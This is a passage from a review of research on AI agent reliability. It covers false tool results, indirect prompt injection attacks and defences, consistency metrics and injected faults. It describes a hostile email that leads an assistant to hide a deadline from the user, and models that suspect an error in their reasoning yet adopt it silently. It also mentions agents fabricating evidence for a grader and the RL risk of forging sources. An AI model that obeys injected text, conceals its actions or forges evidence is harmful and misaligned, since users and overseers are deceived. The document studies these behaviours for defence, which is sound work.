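A model that resisted false results from one tool did not necessarily resist them from another. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself, yet adopted the false result on 60.2% of those. Both Qwen models tested with and without reasoning adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools when they reasoned. By contrast, Yin and colleagues had found that reasoning made models invent tools more often.

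To see whether stronger models do better, Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible false answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. These results are better than the averages for the 14 models, but the sample is small. For Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

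Errors add up when a task needs more than one tool. In 54 further problems, the agent had to look up a literary fact, find the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct returns, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy. When the researchers falsified the returns from both tools, accuracy fell to 19.8% with search and the code executor, and to 26.2% with the sub-agent and the code executor.

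These scores are close to what independent errors would produce. In the tasks with search, the models avoided the false fact 37.4% of the time and the false calculation 47.3% of the time, which multiply to 17.7%. The scores therefore give little sign that rejecting one false result made the models more careful with the other.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor, but 1.8% of the time when the user's message stated it. The source made little difference for the other two tools, so a general tendency to trust tools more than people doesn't explain the gap. Models adopted false search results 75.4% of the time when they came from the tool and 77.4% of the time when the user supplied them. For the sub-agent's reports, the figures were 39.0% and 36.7%.

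The large gap appears only in arithmetic, where a model can usually work out the answer itself. The conditions also differed in more than the source of the number. With the code executor, the prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. With the user's number, the model had no executor, so it had to calculate or accept the number, and it seems to have calculated. A model that delegates a calculation to a tool often has no answer of its own to compare with the result. The experiment therefore shows the effect of delegating at least as much as that of trusting the number's source.

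When the number was correct, accuracy was 3.2 points lower if it came from the user than if it came from the executor, presumably because models that calculated independently sometimes replaced a right number with a wrong one.

### Conflicts that the user never sees

Models sometimes adopted a false result even though they had questioned it in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues had another model search the reasoning for statements that a result was wrong, suspicious or inconsistent. In the 173 answers where Qwen3-235B-Think adopted a plausible error from the code executor, its reasoning contained such a statement 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. The model warned the user in only 12 of these answers. The smaller Qwen3-30B-Think adopted such errors in 355 answers. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% of them, and it never warned the user.

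The 96.0% probably overstates how often the model suspected the false value, because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The presence of the correct value is stronger evidence of suspicion. The rates for GPT models were much lower, but their provider releases only summaries of the reasoning, so the comparison is not very informative.

Of the 25,659 answers that adopted a false result, counting all error types across search and the code executor, 4.2% included a warning to the user. Muse Glimmer wrote two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. The prompts asked for a short answer in a fixed format and did not mention warnings, which may have discouraged models from giving them. The format still allowed warnings, since Muse Glimmer had the same prompts and warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers that adopted a falsehood.

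### When to trust the tool

Following a tool against one's own memory is often correct. Suppose a model's memory is right 90% of the time, a tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on a question, and exactly one of them is right. The probabilities of the two possible situations are:

P(tool right, memory wrong) = 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099

P(tool wrong, memory right) = 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

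The odds favour the tool by 11 to 1. If the tool is right with probability t and memory with probability m, the odds in favour of the tool are:

[t / (1 − t)] / [m / (1 − m)]

So the model should follow the tool whenever t is greater than m. A model that always did this would have an override rate of 100% in an experiment where every return is false. But in ordinary use, it would be wrong on 1% of questions, compared with 10% if it relied on memory.

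Multiplying the override rate by the share of a tool's returns that are false therefore gives an estimate of how often the tool turns a right answer into a wrong one. With a code executor that almost never returns a wrong number, even an override rate of 33.5% causes few errors. The same rate would cause more errors with search engines and sub-agents, which make mistakes regularly.

By this calculation, much of the models' deference to recent search results on changing facts is reasonable, because a model cannot tell from memory whether, for example, a country has a new leader. Most of their deference to the sub-agent on the multiple-choice questions is reasonable too. Without the report, the models got only 40.3% of those questions right. Even if one report in ten were false, the odds would be about 13 to 1 in favour of the report when it disagreed with the model's own answer.

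Whether a model should trust its memory over a tool depends on how reliable its memory is on the particular question. All 14 models could say without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. If a model is right 99.9% of the time about facts it knows this well, and the tool is right 99% of the time, the odds favour memory by about 10 to 1 when the two disagree. Several models still switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results. The override rate was 53.9% on questions whose answers never change and 56.1% on those whose answers change fast, so the models apparently took little account of whether their memory could be out of date.

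The formula also ignores the returned value. A fuller calculation would multiply the odds by how much more likely a correct tool is to return that value than a faulty one. A correct search never gives "11" as the name of a chancellor, so this factor is zero, and the odds become zero regardless of the tool's record. Models do respond to absurdity, since unrelated search answers had an override rate of only 6.6%, but the rate for large numerical errors was still 22.7%.

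Even when the calculation favors the tool, the model should still mention the conflict. At odds of 11 to 1, there is one chance in twelve that the tool is wrong. Someone about to act on the answer would want to know that, and the model could tell them in one sentence.

### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. "Compare" tells the model to check a result against what it already knows. "Verify" tells it to make one substantially different check if a result conflicts with its knowledge. "Disclose" tells it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table shows the adoption rate for plausible errors and then accuracy when the tool's returns were correct.

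| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The "compare" instruction made the models more sceptical of both true and false results. With the sub-agent, it reduced false claims by 9.7 points and true ones by 4.4. If losing a true claim mattered as much as removing a false one, the instruction would be worth using only when more than about 31% of reports were false. In search, nearly all the lost accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. With the instruction, false results reached this model on only about half of the questions, compared with 90% without it, so it probably searched less.

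"Verify" did not reduce accuracy, although it calls for extra tool use, which takes time and money. It might work better in practice, because the researchers also falsified the results of follow-up searches, whereas on the real web a second source may be right. The code executor's errors were easier to detect because its error factor stayed the same throughout a problem. A model could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1 and getting, say, 1.2.

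A search provider could also label its results by reliability. When every false result was labelled "low" and the prompt told the models to consider the label, the rate at which they adopted the falsehood fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "high", it was 74.9%. Naming the source had a similarly small effect, and models adopted a falsehood about as often from Reuters (72.2%) as from Reddit (72.0%). Without the instruction to consider them, labels made no significant difference. The provider would also have to know which results were unreliable, in which case it could often leave them out.

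Further training did little to stop models from adopting false returns. The best result came from using DPO to train Qwen3-30B to prefer answers that resisted a false return, which lowered its adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4% and its accuracy with correct returns by 1.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of good behaviour, including some of resistance, raised its adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6% and lowered its accuracy by 8.9 points. Rewarding right answers through RL preserved accuracy but increased adoption in two of three models. These experiments used only a few hundred training examples or questions each, so larger ones might succeed.

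Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, had better results with RL in medicine. Their agent examines chest X-rays with several diagnostic programs, each of which makes different mistakes. A program that is good at spotting an enlarged heart may miss fluid around the lungs, for instance. The agent gives a probability p that the patient has a condition, and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. The main part of its reward is:

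1 − (p − y)²

If the patient has an enlarged heart and the agent gives a probability of 0.8, it receives a reward of 0.96. If most of the programs missed the condition, it receives another 0.1 for correctly overruling them. It loses 0.1 if it overrules a majority that was right, so the reward doesn't favor distrusting the programs in general. Training also concentrates on cases where the programs disagree. Gan and colleagues report average gains of 7.5% in accuracy and 6.8% in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

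The two sets of results are compatible. Gan and colleagues' agent can compare several programs with one another and with the image. In Yang and colleagues' search test, every result that addressed the question supported the same falsehood, and the model could check them only against its memory.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these activations to tell correct results from false ones, even among results the model had accepted. It scored between 0.993 and 1.000 in three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the activations carried information about the error that the models' answers did not reflect. The classifier may have picked up on unusual-looking numbers in the results, though, which would not require the model to represent the results as false.

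The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction associated with false results. A small push to Qwen3-30B reduced adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%, without lowering accuracy when returns were correct. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, even the small push lowered accuracy with false returns from 17% to 7%, so steering a model to reject a number does not always help it find the right one.

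### Instructions hidden in tool returns

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a model's input to replace the instructions the model should follow. The user writes this text in a direct attack, while in an indirect attack someone else puts it where a tool will retrieve it, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The model reads the text together with the user's request and has to infer which sentences are instructions.

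The calculation of when to trust a tool does not help here, because it is valid only when the tool's errors are unrelated to the question, and an attacker chooses where to place them. If one message in 100 in a mailbox is hostile, it may still be the only one that asks for a payment. Reliability also does not give a source authority over the agent, so even an accurate web page should not determine what the agent does with the user's files.

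Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, emphasise that a successful attack can also be concealed from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. A log of the assistant's actions would show the attack, but such logs are long and few people read them.

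### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants attacked AI agents across 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

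*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% in an earlier competition. That figure probably reflects whether anyone eventually succeeded, while the newer figures are rates per attempt, so the two results do not show a fall from 100% to 8.5%. The number of attempts makes a large difference, as the table shows.

| Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
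| Competition by Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 1 | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Anthropic model, February 2026, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Same model, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Same model, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, selected past attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |

VentureBeat reported the three rates for the Anthropic model from a system card. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would reach about 79%. It actually took 200, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently and given in to others easily. The rate after many attempts is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

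The figures for OpenAI's two models come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test used 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions. Astra's 8.5% is a much better result than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% because Astra's figure allows 15 attempts. In another test, OpenAI planted improper instructions, such as requests for private information, on a simulated message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

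These tests can overstate or understate real risk. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. But a fixed set of old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, because a skilled attacker would adapt to the new model. Organisers therefore keep repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds through August 2026, as well as a public bug bounty for attacks on agents in real use.

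Indirect attacks remain harder to stop than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. Newer models are improving, however. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

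### The main defences

Developers can train a model to resist these attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to invent attacks for the model to practise on, while also training the model to complete legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's own tests, which also use GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. On the outside attacks in the table, it fell by a factor of only about three. The two tests count attempts differently, but the gap suggests that training protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples.

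Filters and monitors are separate programs that check what the model reads for hostile text or its actions for suspicious behaviour. They catch some attacks that training misses, but they can be fooled. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers defeated defences previously reported to hold attack success to 0%. The Anthropic model's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts, but not to near zero.

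Other defences limit what an attack can achieve. OpenAI's agents follow a confirmation policy, which requires the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. OpenAI tested it on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and in 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users have to answer more questions under the policy, and those who approve every request without reading it gain little protection. The policy also depends on the model asking for approval, which a successful attack may prevent.

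Limits enforced by ordinary software do not depend on the model's judgement. If an agent that reads strangers' emails has no tool for sending money, no email can make it send any. These limits also make the agent less useful, since people often want one agent that can both read an invoice and pay it.

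## Repeated runs and injected faults

An agent can fail even when nobody attacks it and its tools return no false information. It may take different steps the second time it attempts a task, or give up when a server times out. Researchers measure such failures by running the same task many times and breaking tools on purpose.

### What a single score hides

Suppose agent A always solves the same half of the tasks, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both succeed in half of their runs on average, but pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, is 50% for agent A and about 6% (0.5⁴) for agent B. A company can learn which tasks agent A fails and give those to people, but it can't do the same with agent B, which might fail any task.

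The usual estimate of pass^k from c successes in n runs is C(c, k) / C(n, k). It is right on average, but for a single task it is very noisy when k is close to n. If exactly one run fails, the estimate is (n − k)/n, which depends heavily on n. The table shows estimates of pass^4 for an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time, so its true pass^4 is 66%.

| Runs of the task | Estimate if one run fails | Standard deviation of the estimate |
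|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 47 points |
| 8 | 50% | 32 points |
| 20 | 80% | 20 points |

Averaging over 26 such tasks reduces the standard deviations to about 9, 6 and 4 points. Four runs are therefore too few to separate agents that are only a few points apart on a small benchmark, although they are enough to calculate pass^4.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions typically require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more, and people typically answer over 90% correctly. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers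 had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

They ran every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model picks tokens. Results can still vary at this setting because of rounding differences and changing server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, software made tool calls fail at a nominal rate of 20%, or changed the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for violations such as incorrect refunds.

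From these runs the researchers calculated twelve measures, all between 0 and 1. The main measure of consistency concerns outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, its score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five runs overstate consistency somewhat because they can agree by luck, so an agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

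The first draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. *New Paper*, a blog post about that draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores of 30% to 75%, which are in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

Two other measures compare the agent's actions in different runs. Suppose it looks up a booking, cancels it and then issues a refund in one run, but looks up the booking, issues the refund and then cancels in another. Both runs use each action equally often, so the measure that ignores order gives 1. The measure that counts order gives 1/3, because turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits. A fourth measure of consistency falls as the agent's costs vary more from run to run.

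Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

Predictability has three measures. Calibration compares the agent's average confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score reflects both. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is:

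1 − average of (c − y)²

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes the two safety measures, which are how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

Some of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues wanted to be independent of accuracy still depend on it. Suppose an agent with accuracy a always states a as its confidence. Its Brier score is 1 − a(1 − a), which rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%, even though its stated confidence cannot distinguish its successes from its failures at either level.

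### Reliability over two years of models

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for all 15 agents. The table shows the lowest and highest scores.

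| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tolerance of tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of changed interfaces | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

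Outcome consistency remained low for many agents. An agent can also score high by failing consistently, as the least accurate agent did with a score of 0.80. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve as much. A model's average confidence may correctly reflect a failure rate of about 30% without indicating which tasks it will fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Letting agents act alone whenever their confidence was high would therefore give a company little protection.

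Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed interfaces, but rewording lowered accuracy substantially for some models, particularly on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run a very different web search, whereas the airline's tools leave fewer ways to go wrong. Some of the drop may also have come from GPT-4o changing the content of questions when it reworded them. In one sample, the original question refers to the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the reworded one gives away the answer to that step by naming Paris. GPT-4o could also have accidentally removed information from other questions.

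Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

The overall gains look small partly because of how the researchers constructed the score. Robustness counts for a third of it, and even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on robustness, so that part had little room to improve. The lowest-scoring agent in the table falls 0.31 short of perfect reliability and the highest falls 0.13 short, which is a considerable difference. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. Agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend in their draft continued in a straight line, but they doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

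### Limits and the objection from capability

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and other scaffolds could give quite different results. The choice of measures is partly subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where a higher setting can improve accuracy. The safety scores rely on a language model's judgement.

The benchmarks also needed repairs. The Princeton team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an input file and from online copies of the benchmark, and that some file paths revealed which test they were taking. The team fixed these leaks and other problems, including a missing piece of software that had made every task with an Excel file fail. An agent that failed those tasks on every run for this reason would have looked perfectly consistent on them.

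The dashboard has no models newer than those in the paper. The latest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the team says it has not yet evaluated Opus 4.8.

Until agents are perfect, reliability needs to be measured separately, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make this unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence. But they argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

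However, the objection has some force even when accuracy is well below 100%. At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81, the score when every task has the same 5% risk of failure. But an airline that handles 1,000 requests a day would still have 50 failures and would not know where to look for them. In the blog post, the researchers estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped mattering. They don't explain how they derived that range, and the right figure surely depends on how much harm a failure does.

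### Claw-Eval and higher fault rates

A second benchmark, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture of how agents handle faults. It tested 14 models on up to 300 tasks, with three runs of each. The fault experiment used 161 tasks involving simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records, and injected faults into 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of calls to these services. Of the faults, 35% were "too many requests" errors, 35% were server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds.

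The faults lowered pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) only slightly but lowered pass^3 (success in all three) sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models in the main experiment, pass@3 fell from about 81% to 77% as the fault rate rose from zero to 60%, while pass^3 fell from 71% to 57%. The largest drop in pass^3 among the three was 24 points. Additional models lost an average of 3.1 points of pass@3 and 9.3 points of pass^3.

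This seems to conflict with the near-perfect fault scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study, but far fewer faults reached their agents. Their text says that the agent may retry a failed call. In their published outline of the code, however, the fault-injecting software makes up to three retries itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent then sees a fault only if all three fail:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 2.1%

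In Claw-Eval, the agent has to retry failed calls itself. At the 60% setting, about 42% of calls return an error and another 18% are only slow. That is about twenty times as many visible errors as in the other study.

The two studies also use different measures. Suppose faults lower an agent's chance of success on every task from 95% to 87%. Rabanser and colleagues' measure would be 0.87/0.95, or 0.92, which looks robust. Pass@3 would stay above 99%. But pass^3 would fall from 86% to 66%, because all three runs must succeed and each now has a higher risk of failure. An agent can therefore tolerate faults well on average but become much less dependable for someone who needs every run to succeed.

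Part of the drop in Claw-Eval may also come from its scoring. Leaving aside safety violations, which reduce the score to zero, a run passes if:

0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery ≥ 0.75

Recovery is the share of affected tools from which the agent later gets a successful response, and it counts as 1 if no tool returned an error. Without faults, an agent passes if it completes about 69% of the task, but if it recovers only half of the affected tools, it has to complete 81%. The same work can therefore pass without faults and fail with them. Comparing completion scores alone would show how much this affects the results.

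Both studies inject faults that an agent can see and often fix by trying again. Retrying does not help with stale or contradictory data, which resemble the plausible false returns in earlier experiments. In one of Claw-Eval's tasks, a company's help pages include one article on installing a program and another saying that the program is being replaced. Only two of the 14 models handled this correctly in all three runs. In another task, the to-do list has deadlines on days that the calendar shows as fully booked, and no model passed in any run.

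Claw-Eval also has results for newer models, without injected faults. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, pass@3 rose by 10.5 points but pass^3 by only 4.4. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains were 8.5 and 2.7 points. This fits the finding that consistency lags behind ability. However, the gap also widens when a model starts to solve a hard task occasionally, so it does not mean that the newer models became less dependable on tasks the older ones could do.

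### A smaller test of rewording and faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, rewording and faults in one experiment with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The 20 tasks involved meetings, flights, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with heavier changes, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. Besides rewording, these changes included adding irrelevant details and having the user correct a request partway through.

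Gupta also reports that messages about too many requests did more harm than timeouts: agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with the former and 98.75% with the latter. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four failures. Agents using the simple reason-act-observe loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for agents that also wrote reflections on their mistakes. That difference could be chance too, but it gives no reason to expect more elaborate agents to recover better.

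### Stable tool choice and correct results

Repeating a task could reveal likely failures even when nobody knows the right answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, producing 1,140 traces (records of an agent's tool calls). The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models.

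Yagubyan scored the similarity of the tool sequences across the ten runs, using the same kind of edit count as the measure of action order above. When the similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Differences in the tool arguments, such as the wording of a search or an email, were not significantly related to correctness.

Part of this link is built into the test, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools. An agent that sometimes skips one will have both varied sequences and wrong runs. The correlation between stable tool choice and correctness was also modest, at 0.32. Stability can therefore help identify tasks to inspect, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time will also look stable.

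Yagubyan recommends comparing an agent's first two calls with a reference run, since 60% of differences between runs first appeared there. But most of the tasks need only one to three calls, so the first two often make up most of the run, and the finding may not apply to long tasks. The advice to test tool calls instead of the final message is better supported, because final messages were identical less than 5% of the time overall, even though the tool sequences were usually similar.

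### Agents that operate a computer

Repeated runs differ even more when agents control a whole computer. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs and web browsers. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore had mixed results on roughly two-fifths of the tasks, succeeding in some runs and failing in others.

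The researchers tested several possible causes and found that randomness in choosing tokens explains only part of the problem. Setting the temperature to zero and using software that removes the effects of server load raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. If a model's most likely first step is a mistake, removing randomness can make it repeat that mistake every time.

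Cosmetic changes to the screen also mattered. They lowered pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger models.

| Model | Pass^3, original instructions | Pass^3, clarified | Pass^3, retries with specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
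| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

The researchers clarified the instructions using the program that grades the tasks, so the new versions included what the grader would check. Real users have no such program, but they often know what they want and haven't written it down. In the last column, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure, and the agent could retry up to five times. Part of that gain comes from the extra attempts, since Kimi reached 49.6% when the agent could retry without an explanation.

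### How far to trust a ranking

Running every task more often makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate variation between runs of the same task from variation between tasks. If a benchmark has M tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks of interest, and the agent attempts each one N times, the variance of its average success rate is:

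(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. More runs shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

A hypothetical agent that succeeds 95% of the time on half of all tasks and 45% on the rest has a τ² of 0.0625 and a v of 0.1475. On a benchmark with 26 tasks, the standard error of its score is 9.0 points with one run per task, 5.9 points with five, and 4.9 points with an unlimited number. With 165 tasks and five runs per task, it is 2.4 points. The 26 airline tasks are therefore too few to predict how agents a few points apart would rank on other airline tasks. More runs also cannot correct for benchmark tasks that are unlike the ones users bring.

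Comparing two systems on the same tasks gives a clearer result because it cancels much of the variation between tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count how many tasks an agent starts to solve in every run after a change, and how many it no longer solves in every run. With clarified instructions, GPT-5 gained 48 more of these tasks than it lost. Counting losses separately also exposes regressions that an average can obscure.

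### Design choices with support

These studies most strongly support making the task clear. Clarified instructions improved consistency on OSWorld, and Yagubyan found that agents' arguments varied much more on ambiguous requests than on specific ones. An agent can also ask the user to clarify. In one Claw-Eval task, the user wants to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people with that name. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they picked one of the three without asking which.

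The quality of an agent's questions seems to matter more than their number. Across 13 models in Claw-Eval's simulated consultations, pass^3 correlated at 0.87 with question quality and hardly at all with the length of the conversation. The first correlation is partly automatic, however, because the grades for questioning also count towards the task score.

The scaffold can handle brief faults. If it makes the retries that Rabanser and colleagues outline, a 20% fault rate falls to 2% before any results reach the model. Retrying is safe only for calls that are harmless to repeat or that carry an identifier to prevent duplicates.

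More reasoning can help, but developers have to test it for each model. In Claw-Eval, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from low to high increased its pass^3 from 32.3% to 55.9%. For GPT-5.4, the same change raised it only from 57.8% to 60.2%, and the medium setting scored slightly higher than either.

A language model should not judge compliance with rules that software can check. Ye and colleagues gave a model the full record of each run and the grading code, and it still missed 12 of 27 safety violations that simple rules had caught. Giving it the services' own logs did not help. Rabanser and colleagues' safety scores, which rely on this kind of judge, may therefore be too favourable. They also claim, with hindsight, that such tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind incidents like the Replit agent's deletion of a database, and that claim calls for the same caution.

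Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but is unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a test environment. For example, a company could require its customer-service agent to reach a certain pass^k on the company's own requests, worded in several ways and with some of the agent's tools failing.

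## Incidents on real computer systems

A person can ignore a wrong answer from a model, but when an agent can write to a database, spend money or send messages, its mistakes take effect before anyone reads about them. Whether anyone can undo them depends on things the agent doesn't control, such as a backup or a shop's refund policy. The mistakes may also affect people who never used the agent.

### WebGPT's warning

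Nakano and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2021. They wrote that if WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Their human demonstrators never did this, but the researchers thought RL would probably reinforce the behavior if the model discovered it by chance. GRPO can strongly reinforce a rare success. If one attempt out of 16 receives a reward of 1 and the others receive −1, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, even if the model forged its source.

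"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, because its browser could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and the model was far too weak to get around those limits. The paper argued that developers of more capable models should meet a higher standard of proof before allowing web access, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests to help catch a model exploiting its access early.

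In one of the cases below, agents tried to fabricate evidence for an automated grader. Most of the other cases are more mundane.

### Plain errors

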